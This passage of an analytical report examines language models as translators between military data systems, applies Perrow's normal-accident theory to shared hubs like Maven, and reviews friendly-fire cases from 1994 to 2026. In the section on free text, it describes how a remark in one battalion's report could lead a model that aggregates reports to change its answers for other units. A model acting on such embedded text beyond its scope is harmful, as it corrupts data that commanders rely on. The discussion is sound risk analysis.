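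Experiments suggest that this background knowledge helps. *LLMATCH* (2025) and *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) both compared methods based on language models with an older program called COMA. In the first study, the language-model methods maintained their performance on both simple and complex matching tasks. In the second, they beat COMA on a set of hospital records, where matching depends heavily on knowing medical vocabulary. The advantage may not carry over fully to military databases, whose abbreviations and documentation are often restricted and so less common in training text. The second study also notes that people still need to check the proposed matches.

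Once the fields match, the language model can convert each message as it arrives, or it can write an adapter once for ordinary software to run. Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, tested both approaches with freely available models. When the task included a unit conversion, every model that converted messages directly failed. The best result, an average success rate of 75 per cent, came from a model that wrote code.

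*SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) repeated the comparison with six commercial models on ten tasks, such as passing readings from one version of a weather service to another. A result counted as correct only if the whole output matched a prepared answer. Models that wrote code got between 73 and 90 per cent right, depending on the model. The table gives averages across all six models for seven of the tasks.

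| Task | Model converts each message | Model writes an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the style of field names | 100% | 100% |
| Flattening a nested record | 100% | 100% |
| Converting date formats | 56% | 95% |
| Moving between versions of a weather service | 56% | 78% |
| Converting sensor readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit | 56% | 50% |
| Renaming computer-performance measurements to a standard | 50% | 56% |
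| Several kinds of mismatch together | 56% | 61% |

The models nearly always put data in the right fields, and most of their mistakes were wrong values, which automatic checks can miss. If a model copies 4,000 gallons into a field called "fuel_litres" without converting it, a check that the field contains a number will pass, but the battalion will appear to have about a quarter of the fuel it really has. Larsen and Moghaddam added safeguards, including a vote among several attempts and a fixed table of common conversions, but these improved accuracy only modestly, and in some cases the vote chose a worse answer.

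The low scores on temperature may overstate the weakness. Two models designed to reason at length failed the sensor task every time, while two others converted the readings directly without error. Larsen and Moghaddam suspect that long reasoning introduces errors into simple arithmetic. They also wrote the answer keys by hand and ran each combination only three times, so a quirk in one key could account for part of the pattern. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, which were among those tested. The study's only figure for comparison with conventional adapters is their speed, under a millisecond, and it gives no error rate for the engineers who write them.

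*LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026) found the opposite weakness in a test on car-design software. Two models small enough to run on local computers translated every element of a design correctly between two modelling languages, but sometimes broke the strict grammar of the output. Grammar errors are easier to fix. *From Over-Reliance to Smart Integration* (Giabbanelli, Beverley and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the output with a conventional program and returning any error messages to the model until the file is valid, though this would not find the missing gallons.

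### Reports, orders and message formats

Much of what a headquarters knows has never been in a database. A patrol might report "two trucks down, low on diesel until resupply gets through", and the next patrol will word the same information differently. To make such a report searchable, software gives a language model the text and a list of fields to fill, such as unit, equipment lost and fuel state. The model finds the phrases that belong in each field, and ordinary software checks that no required field is empty before it stores the record. The answer to the fuel question could then use a report that arrived an hour ago as well as yesterday's official return.

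Orders are harder because they also contain intentions. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a language model to extract a unit's tasks and objectives from its higher headquarters' written order. In a battalion-level example, the purpose is to make room for the forces that follow, a constraint is a river running from east to west, and the end-state is a neutralised enemy. The extracted details would go into a planning system that compares possible plans in a simulation, a job that conventional rule-based software does now. Real orders are much more complicated than the example, and a constraint the model overlooked would be missing from every plan the system compared.

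*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested four common ways of processing documents with language models, using four file formats, and found that the format alone could cause errors. A headquarters that receives one unit's report as a spreadsheet and another's as a formatted document could therefore get different answers from similar facts.

Armed forces have long tried to avoid the problem by standardising their messages. NATO's catalogue contains over 400 message types, according to Systematic, a Danish company that sells software for them. Conventional software can read a correctly formatted message exactly, so a language model is most useful for free-text remarks, partners who use another standard, and older systems that nobody has updated. Standards are also slow to arrive. A speaker quoted in *NATO Needs to Speak One Data Language* (2025), from the American training and simulation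 association NTSA, complained that soldiers may first see a new standard after five or six years, when it is already out of date.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how accurately language models translate these military message formats. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists interoperability between systems and allies as a possible use, but Microsoft's Copilot chatbot suggested it. The nearest evidence is Larsen and Moghaddam's experiment, whose messages all used JSON, a web format that attaches a name to every value. In NATO's older text format, the meaning of a value often depends on its position in the line, so a model that dropped one field could change the meaning of those after it. Militaries may well have tested this privately, and a public test could be done inexpensively with made-up messages.

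### Does it make targeting five times faster?

The only published number for the language model's contribution to targeting comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models for Maven. The official told Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate without describing a measurement behind it. It is unclear which task got faster, whether anyone timed it, or whether the two gains multiply to a fiftyfold increase.

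The estimated fivefold gain is possible only if reading, searching and typing take up at least 80 per cent of the time between detecting a target and striking it. If they take up half, a language model that did all of them instantly would only double the overall speed. A share of 80 per cent is possible, given Drew Cukor's impression that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. But the official was describing what language models add after computer vision, when Maven's adapters and shared map had presumably removed much of that work already. The estimate is easier to believe for a single task, such as summarising a stack of reports, than for targeting as a whole.

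Manson herself describes a more limited role for the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that language models speed up the processes that allow a quick decision, but aren't finding the targets. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she says the total of a thousand targets struck on the first day of the war with Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI". Sean Batir, then Project Maven's chief technology officer, reported "a very positive result" from early work with language models, according to SpaceNews, again without giving a figure. A useful test would give two groups of staff the same targets and the same version of Maven, switch the language model off for one group, and compare their speed and mistakes.

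### What still needs a fixed link

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that language models can serve as a universal connector because an agent can match the fields in two data formats, read the documentation for each system's interface, and write the code that joins them, with very little human help. This is plausible for much of the swivel-chair work of copying data between systems by hand. Reports, spreadsheets, exported tables and well-documented databases can become usable without an engineer writing an adapter for each pair of systems.

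The model still needs access to the systems it connects. Its skill with language cannot remove the closed interfaces and classification rules that keep them apart, because doing so takes permission and money.

A model that translates live is also too slow for fire control. In Larsen and Moghaddam's test, the quickest model took about ten seconds to produce a new translation, and the slowest took well over a minute. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers around three kilometres in ten seconds. Newer models may be quicker, but fire control also needs a predictable delay. Even in Palantir's Link 16 example, which Rozouvan reported, the message to the aircraft has a fixed format. Earlier in the chain, a language model might help an officer choose the target, while conventional software encodes the message.

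An adapter written by a language model largely avoids the delay. Larsen and Moghaddam found that once the code was written, messages passed through it in under a millisecond. The finished adapter is an ordinary fixed link, so engineers can test it like any other before connecting it to a weapon. But they lose the flexibility that made the model attractive, because a change in either system means writing and testing the adapter again. For much of the connecting work, the model is therefore probably more useful for writing adapters quickly than for translating messages live.

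Weak radio links are another limit. The largest models run in data centres, and a unit whose communications are jammed may be unable to reach one, although it might still be able to send its position in a short coded message. Smaller models can run locally. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers partner with Navy to provide expeditionary AI translation tool* describes a speech translator that works without a network. But a translator needs only the speech it is translating, while a local model asked about fuel has to rely on data it received before the link failed.

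The Pentagon nevertheless wants to use ordinary language closer to the effectors. In early 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that directs groups of autonomous vehicles and lets people "work the way they already command", as quoted in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). The paper considers agents built on language models the obvious way to do this. An agent could turn "watch the north side of the river until dark" into a task for each drone, but each drone's autopilot would presumably still use conventional control software to keep the drone in the air, correcting its course many times a second.

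Some differences between systems would remain even with perfect translation. Giabbanelli and colleagues, writing about military and civilian simulations, point out that engineers have pursued interoperability for more than three decades, but technical standards could not remove the differences in what each simulation was built to represent. They think language models may help bridge such differences, but advise using a purpose-built tool wherever one exists and having the model translate for it. The same problem arises with two readiness databases if one lists a battalion as "ready" when its vehicles run, and the other only when its crews are also trained. A model can detect the mismatch and warn the officer, but it can't determine from the first database whether the crews are trained, because nobody recorded that there.

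## Why might joined systems interact in ways nobody planned?

When a platform joins two military systems, each can affect the other in ways that the engineers who built the connection may not have foreseen. The best-known theory of why this can be dangerous comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make some accidents unavoidable, however careful the people in charge are.

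### Perrow's two conditions

Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can affect each other in unexpected and hard-to-see ways. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's definition, which refers to interactions "outside the normal production sequence". If a machine on an assembly line jams, the machines after it stop, and anyone on the factory floor can see why. But in a nuclear plant, a leaking pipe may wet an instrument in a different system, and the operators see a strange reading that seems unrelated to the pipe.

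A tightly coupled system has so little slack that one event quickly forces the next. *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, explains that once a process in such a system has started, it has to finish within a certain period. According to AHRQ, many health-care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Coupling varies in armed forces too, from loose in a spare-parts depot to tight on a ship under missile attack.

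An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. A battalion loses its radio link, and the tracker of friendly units keeps showing its last known position, as designed. The battalion then advances, and its headquarters is an hour late updating the boundary on the shared map. An artillery staff elsewhere looks at the map, sees no friendly troops near a target and prepares to fire. The lost link and the late boundary would each matter little alone, but together they put the battalion at risk of being shelled by its own side. Someone would probably telephone first if the guns were due to fire in two hours, but probably not if they were due to fire in two minutes.

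Perrow argues that no organisation can prevent every small fault. In a complex enough system, nobody can foresee all the ways small faults might combine, and operators who face a new combination may not understand what is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work it out. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, though they may be very rare.

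Perrow argues that more safeguards don't necessarily help, because every extra alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. *A theory of complexity escalation and collapse for system of systems* (2015) extends this argument to large systems made up of smaller ones. If managers respond to each new problem by adding another constraint, without understanding how the systems affect each other, they can create more ways for the whole to fail unexpectedly.

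Perrow later applied the theory to network-centric warfare, the forerunner of CJADC2, in his chapter *Difficulties with Network Centric Warfare* (2004). He saw some use in stovepipes, or separate systems built by independent groups, because the groups can try different solutions and one is likely to be more inventive than the rest. But these systems can't communicate with each other. A single official system avoids that problem, but it is harder to adapt when circumstances change, and it gives an enemy one large target. Patching the existing stovepipes together makes each less useful to its own users and gives errors more chances to interact. Perrow still thought the Pentagon had to pursue networks, because its enemies could already damage stovepipes. He argued mostly from theory and from civilian networks, and described himself as new to the subject.

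### Can anyone prove Perrow wrong?

It is hard to say what evidence would count against Perrow's theory of normal accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that the absence of a normal accident so far never rules out a future one. If every command used Maven for twenty years without such an accident, a supporter of Perrow could say that one was still to come. Good management would not settle the matter either. According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow maintained that these accidents were inevitable even in organisations that followed the practices of unusually reliable ones.

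MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) was more favorable, and argued that Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters after 1984 had confirmed Perrow's warnings. But Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, finds the concepts so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers, and thinks it covers very few. Loose definitions also make it easy to fit a disaster to the theory afterwards, which weakens a list of disasters as evidence for it.

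Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies the safety of complex systems, accepts that complexity and coupling increase risk but not that accidents are inevitable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning spare parts and backup systems. Redundancy adds complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the connections between parts. They can also prepare for an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as they do when they equip ships with lifeboats.

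Dulac and colleagues also note that Perrow concentrates on accidents that begin with a failure. Parts can work as their designers intended and still interact dangerously, as the tracker did when it kept showing the battalion's last position. Reliability is therefore different from safety, and a force could make every radar, database and language model more reliable without removing the danger. On this view, designers have more dangers to consider than Perrow described, but also more ways to prevent accidents.

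Air traffic control is Dulac and colleagues' main example of prevention. The system divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and strictly limits interactions between them, such as the handover of an aircraft from one controller to the next. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Other researchers had cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that both are loosely coupled, and that the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay or cancel flights. Much of that slack disappears in war, so a military platform's good record in exercises may not carry over to combat.

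### Weick's sealed-off breakdowns

In 1976, the organisational theorist Karl Weick published an essay on American schools that helps explain what separation protects. Weick called schools, districts and states loosely coupled because they belong to one system but run largely independently of each other. *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems* (Labaree, 2023), a summary of the essay, lists as one advantage that a breakdown in one part is "relatively sealed off" from the rest. For example, if one district adopts a bad reading scheme, pupils in the next district don't suffer from it.

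In excerpts quoted in Energy Bulletin's *Transition and loosely coupled systems* (2010), Weick says he meant to give reasons why each advantage of loose coupling might also be a liability, not to recommend it. The buffers that keep a bad reading scheme from spreading also slow the spread of a good one, and Labaree describes loose coupling as a chronic frustration for school reformers. The analysts who retyped data between military systems had the same mixed effect.

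Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, recalled criticising theorists who treated interdependence as a constant when it was really a variable. He added that an organisation can be tightly coupled in some respects and loosely coupled in others. On a warship, for example, the defensive gun is tightly linked to the radar but loosely linked to the spare-parts database. Asking whether a force has "joined up" its systems is therefore too general, because the risk depends on the particular connection.

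### Counting the possible interactions

Suppose a force has twelve systems. Engineers need 66 links (12 × 11 ÷ 2) to connect every system directly to every other, but only twelve adapters to connect them all through a hub such as Maven. This saving is a strong reason to build a hub, but the hub does not reduce the number of systems that can affect each other.

If the twelve systems start in four closed groups of three, each system can affect only the two others in its group. Counting A affecting B and B affecting A as two directed pairs gives 24 directed pairs across the force. There are also four sets of three systems whose faults could combine, one in each group. If a hub then joins all twelve systems and passes data both ways, the force has 132 directed pairs and 220 sets of three.

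| Arrangement of the twelve systems | Connections to build | Directed pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed groups of three | 12 links | 24 | 4 |
| Every system linked directly to every other | 66 links | 132 | 220 |
| Every system linked to a hub | 12 adapters | 132 | 220 |

The closed groups and the hub need the same number of connections, but the hub allows 5.5 times as many directed pairs and 55 times as many sets of three. Adding a thirteenth system to the hub takes one more adapter and creates 24 new directed pairs, as many as the whole force had when its groups were closed.

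These are counts of possibilities, not probabilities. Suppose each directed pair causes a harmful interaction once in a thousand years on average. The closed groups would then have one about every 42 years, and the joined force one about every 8 years. But if the hub's designers checked the data passing through it and made each harmful interaction ten times rarer, the joined force would have one about every 76 years and would be safer than the closed groups.

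The count also depends on which way data can travel. If nine of the twelve systems only send data and the other three only receive it, the hub allows 27 directed pairs, barely more than the closed groups did. Many of Maven's sources probably only send data. The number of possible interactions therefore depends heavily on how often a change in Maven gets back to the original system, which is unclear from Palantir's documents.

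Even at this small scale, nobody could keep 220 combinations in mind. Nilchiani and Verma (2023) wrote in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) Opportunities on the Horizon* that one reason no solution for joint command was in wide use was complexity and connectedness beyond human cognitive abilities. Maven has since spread widely, but that doesn't mean anyone understands all the interactions.

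A few ordinary links between systems can have effects that surprise experts. *Caught in the Net* (Mukunda and Troy, 2009) uses the 2008 financial crisis as a warning to designers of military networks. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed, one money-market fund lost $785 million. Alarmed investors pulled out of other such funds, and within a week the credit available to banks had shrunk by about $1 trillion, more than a thousand times the original loss. Anyone predicting this would have had to know how much the fund stood to lose, that its loss would start a panic, and how large the panic would be. Because the crisis spread through panic, the analogy fits the people who read a shared military map better than the software behind it.

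### What the extra links are good for

The same links can carry warnings and corrections. *High reliability organizations* (2019) describes a school of thought, opposed to Perrow's, which holds that several independent channels of communication and decision-making can make a system highly reliable. Suppose two radars watch the same stretch of sky and each misses one aircraft in ten. If they miss aircraft independently, both will miss only one aircraft in a hundred. On separate networks, the crew whose radar missed an aircraft might never learn that the other radar had found it, but a shared map would show it to both crews.

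The benefit depends partly on what a headquarters does when the radars disagree. Suppose each radar also reports an aircraft that isn't there on 5 per cent of nights. A headquarters that reacts to either radar will have a false alarm on almost 10 per cent of nights. If it waits for both to agree, false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent of nights, but it will miss 19 per cent of real aircraft, nearly twice as many as with one radar. These figures assume that the radars make mistakes independently, which is not true if they share a fault.

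Perrow accepted that some networks are resilient. His examples included the Internet, the American power grids and clusters of small firms, in which other units can resend a lost message, supply the missing power or make the missing part. Power grids are a weak example, because a cascading failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in August 2003, but his explanation of why such networks usually work is still useful. They grew gradually by trial and error, their lowest-level units had a lot of autonomy, and they did not depend on one vulnerable source of information. A military hub that is introduced by order from the top and gives every headquarters its main picture of the battle has fewer of these advantages.

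### What free text changes

Putting a language model in the hub doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does change how much anyone can know in advance about what will pass through each connection. The Pentagon's plans for joint command, as Nilchiani and Verma describe them, call for standardised data interfaces. A standard interface accepts only the messages on its list. Suppose an interface accepts 20 types of report about 100 units, each with five possible states. That makes 10,000 possible messages, and a test program could send every one and record what the receiving system does. The test would still miss effects that depend on the order of messages, and there are 100 million possible sequences of two.

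An interface that accepts free text can receive too many different messages for anyone to test them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word messages. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but even the ones that make sense are too many to list, so testers have to work from a sample and hope that real messages resemble it. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* suggests treating the interface between two parts as a part itself. On that view, a language model placed between two databases is another component, and engineers know its behaviour much less completely than they know an adapter's.

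Many standard military messages have a space for free-text remarks, and officers have always talked by radio and telephone, but the reader or listener used to be a person. Suppose that a battalion adds the remark "ignore yesterday's fuel figures, the tanker crew entered them twice". A logistics officer would know that this applied only to that battalion. A language model that had collected reports from six battalions might apply it to all of them. One unit's clerical mistake would then change the model's answers about the other five, through a connection between their fuel records that no engineer had planned.

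A language model also connects systems when someone asks a question, whereas an engineer has to build an adapter in advance. Building one takes time and money, so somebody usually needs a reason for it and has to think about what it should carry. To answer the question about fuel near a bridge, the model may combine three systems in a way nobody has before. Some combinations therefore first occur during an operation rather than a test.

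Engineers can let the model read any text but restrict it to a short list of tool calls, each with a fixed form. Testers then know every action the model can cause, although they still can't list every text that might cause one. That may be enough if the worst possible call displays the wrong depot on a map, but it is much less reassuring if a call can change a target's coordinates. Most of this problem disappears if the model only writes an adapter, which engineers test and then leave unchanged.

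### Speed and dependence

In a 2014 article, the Dutch researchers Bart van Bezooijen and Eric-Hans Kramer applied Perrow's theory to networked military operations and thought that networking would make units more tightly coupled. Supporters of network-centric warfare had expected units with a shared picture to coordinate directly with each other, and some described such a force as loosely coupled because each unit would be free to act. But information technology helps units react faster by removing slack, and "being quicker is a form of tighter coupling", as van Bezooijen and Kramer wrote in a passage quoted in Kramer (2016), *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of “organizational choice” into the principle*. Armies also consist largely of specialised units, such as drone crews and artillery batteries, that need each other for most tasks.

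They concluded that networked operations need decentralised command, but that commanders can keep control only if modules, the groups of units that make up the force, depend on each other weakly. Kramer illustrates the problem with a Dutch task force of 49 units in the Afghan province of Uruzgan between 2006 and 2010. If every unit had a direct relationship with every other, there would be 1,176 relationships, compared with six for a force of four larger units. Arranging the same 49 units in seven groups of seven, with one relationship between each pair of groups, would reduce the total to 168.

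One of the units, which flew drones, had trained in the Netherlands as part of the artillery, in airspace closed to other aircraft. In Uruzgan it shared the airspace with other aircraft. The control tower did not know that a drone couldn't leave at an exact moment, because its engine had to warm up first. Intelligence staff did not know that it couldn't search for a red car, because its camera filmed in black and white. Shortly after one launch, a drone nearly flew into an Apache helicopter.

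Kramer argues that better data links would not have solved the problem. The units didn't understand how their activities affected each other, so they wouldn't have known what to ask. A language model with the drone's manual could probably have given the controllers the information about the engine in seconds, but only if someone had asked or had set it to check for such conflicts.

The case also counts against the view that stovepipes are safe. These units had poor connections, including incompatible radios, but still interacted dangerously because they were flying in the same place. Systems on the same battlefield can affect each other even if they exchange no data, so the closed groups in the arithmetic make the old arrangement look more separate than it was. The case is limited evidence either way. Kramer concedes that the drone unit was poorly prepared and that the task force had few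 incidents, though a colleague found similar problems elsewhere in the task force and on other missions.

Dependence can be "weak" even when a connection is fast and heavily used. The business writer John Hagel, in a definition that Energy Bulletin reproduces, describes loose coupling as designing interfaces so that changes in one module are less likely to cause unexpected changes in others. A battalion could receive its neighbours' positions every second and still depend on them only weakly, if it could carry on when the updates stopped. Mukunda and Troy warn that networked forces may be tempted to give up this ability. A unit that can call on others for everything outside its speciality may do its own job better, but it has less in reserve when they can't help. Perrow suggested testing whether forces could cope by running war games in which communications fail and enemy hackers feed in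 false information.

Selzer (2024), in *Taking Cues From Complexity*, an article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, also expects linked forces to produce outcomes that nobody could predict from the separate parts, but sees this as a source of adaptation rather than a problem. Selzer's examples include bird flocks and cockroaches, which coordinate without a central commander. Kramer has a good answer to such biological comparisons. Evolution produces adaptation through a great many variations, most of which die out, and a military force can't accept losses like that in order to learn.

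### How much of the argument survives?

Perrow's claim that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have serious accidents is of limited use to someone deciding whether to connect two databases. Nobody can test it, and air traffic control suggests that designers can connect many people and machines while keeping accidents rare.

A narrower and more convincing version of the argument is that harmful interactions become more likely when content that nobody has listed can reach a system that acts on it before anyone has time to check. Engineers can check each part of this claim for a particular connection by asking what can pass through it, what the receiving system can do, how long people have to intervene and whether both systems can manage without it. This version is also closer to Perrow's advice. According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Perrow wanted people to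 stop adding complexity to risky systems and to limit how bad a failure could be, and he briefly suggested reducing the coupling, as aviation had done to some extent.

The fuel question does fairly well by this standard. The officer can ask anything, but the model only reads from the databases, and the officer usually has time to check a surprising answer. In Palantir's Link 16 example, the pilot has little time, but the message has a fixed format. An agent that read free-text reports and changed records in several systems without approval would do worse than either, and much of the benefit of a shared picture doesn't require such an agent.

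Even this narrower argument can't establish whether joining systems does more harm than keeping them apart. Perrow's theory covers accidents that connections help to cause, and it includes no estimate of how many people die because a warning in one system didn't reach the people who needed it.

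## What do past accidents show about separated and connected systems?

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of another US aircraft, who were directing the fighters from over Turkey, knew the helicopters were in the area. Inquiries into this and other mistaken shootdowns are some of the best public evidence on whether missing or existing connections between systems do more harm, because investigators could question the crews and examine their equipment.

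### The Black Hawks over Iraq

The helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurds in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The F-15s had to search the zone before any other aircraft entered it, so the pilots did not expect to meet friendly helicopters there. They could have learned about the helicopters from the daily flight orders. But GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, reports that commanders added helicopter flight times to those orders only after the accident.

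The third aircraft was an AWACS, a flying radar station whose crew directs other aircraft. The F-15 pilots twice told the AWACS crew by radio that they had found unknown aircraft. The crew had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near that position but did not pass it on. The helicopter pilots couldn't correct the mistake because their radios were on a different frequency.

The fighter pilots also tried identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no consistent answer. The Black Hawks were using the wrong code for the zone, and the head of the Air Force board said this was the reason. GAO found that conclusion mistaken because, with the settings the pilots described, some of their queries should have been answered whatever code the helicopters used. Air Force analysts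 could not work out why the pilots did not receive an answer to those queries.

Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and the second pilot did not say that he could not confirm this. Standing orders required the pilots to report an unknown aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them from firing, but they did not report it.

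This was a failure to communicate, and the facts in GAO's account can be explained without an unplanned interaction. But a new data link could have prevented it only by showing the helicopters directly to the fighter pilots, since the AWACS crew already had the information and a working radio. The case also weakens the argument that slow, manual steps are a dependable safeguard. Officials told GAO that the rules were meant to slow such encounters down and that the helicopters posed no threat, yet the pilots fired without using the time they had.

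### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, which a battery mistook for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. Both crew members died. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had identified the jet as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the jet's pilot fired at the battery without hurting anyone.

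The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had too few working connections. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries, AWACS aircraft and Navy ships did not routinely share and compare what they were tracking, though people tended to assume they did. The links and software for this were "simply not there". A battery could be "very much alone", and even its closest connection, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

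The way the crews worked made this isolation more dangerous. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Relying on the software makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine missiles while allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. A better network would have given these officers more information, but they would still have needed practice in using it.

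Published figures for Patriot's error rate differ, probably because they include different incidents. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counts two incidents, or 18 per cent of engagements. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, counts three out of 12, or 25 per cent. Both probably start with the nine ballistic missiles and add the two allied aircraft, which gives two out of 11. Ding probably also adds the F-16 incident, which gives three out of 12. The batteries shot down about one allied aircraft for every 20,000 allied flights. The Defense Science Board pointed out that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault might kill someone.

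The F/A-18 case also involved an unplanned interaction. When Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track" of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The radars interfered with each other through the air, so separate data networks for the batteries would not have prevented the false track. A connection to a more distant radar might have exposed it, because that radar would have shown an ordinary aircraft in the same place.

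### The Gettysburg and the links its crew trusted

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

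The cruiser had far more connections than a Patriot battery. It used IFF, the Link 16 datalink, and Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft share radar tracks. But Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. Sailors quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also described recurring IFF faults. Some IFF data were out of date, and some did not match CEC's tracks. A jet could therefore have answered an IFF query correctly and still not appeared as friendly on the display. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core system for working with other units, Business Insider reports.

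The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was faulty. They had come on shift while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025), and investigators wrote of a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

A hidden fault of this kind is dangerous because the crew don't know that a silent contact is now much more likely to be friendly. Suppose 40 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles approach a ship in one night. If IFF normally misses one friendly aircraft in a hundred, then on average 0.4 friendly aircraft and two missiles will not answer, so a silent contact is a missile five times out of six. If a fault silences half the friendly aircraft, 20 aircraft and two missiles will not answer, so a silent contact is a missile only one time in eleven. The display looks the same in both cases,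 so a crew who don't know about the fault may well fire at a silent contact that they would treat with caution if they knew about it.

Others in the strike group had better information. Within about a minute of the first launch, a lawyer on the group's staff noticed that a supposed missile showed as a friendly track. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

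The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, too little questioning of doubtful decisions on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Officials who briefed The War Zone put more of the blame on the equipment. They said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis, the combat system that joins a ship's radar, computers and missiles.

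The two explanations are compatible. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, so its crew had little independent knowledge of where the jets should be. The investigators still concluded that, given all the information available, the captain was wrong to fire. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. If that is right, the crew had frequent reminders that the systems were unreliable.

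The Gettysburg's data links had partly failed, and its crew read the gaps as evidence. A crew with no data link would have known that they had to ask about an unknown aircraft by radio. Connection creates this danger, but the remedy is to make link failures obvious and practise working without the link, as Perrow suggested for networked forces.

### The losses of 2026

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, early in the war with Iran, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026). About a month later, a surface-to-air missile hit another jet flown by one of the same pilots over Iran (CBS News, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*). Neither report establishes why the Kuwaitis fired.

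A missing link between the two countries' systems is only one possible cause of the Kuwaiti shootdowns. The Kuwaiti crews may have had correct information and disregarded it, or a working link may have delivered a wrong label. An inquiry would have to establish whether the crews were receiving American flight data, whether the jets answered IFF queries, and whether anyone ordered a halt. Air University's *Epic Fury* lists a paper that cites the "catastrophic loss of Airmen and assets" as a reason to integrate tactical air defences. The paper may be right about the need, but the shootdowns can't support its argument until someone publishes their cause.

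Even less is public about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The pilot ejected and survived. In a preliminary assessment, the US military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department will now use this phrase in place of "friendly fire". The phrase could equally describe an IFF fault, a broken datalink or a pilot's mistake.

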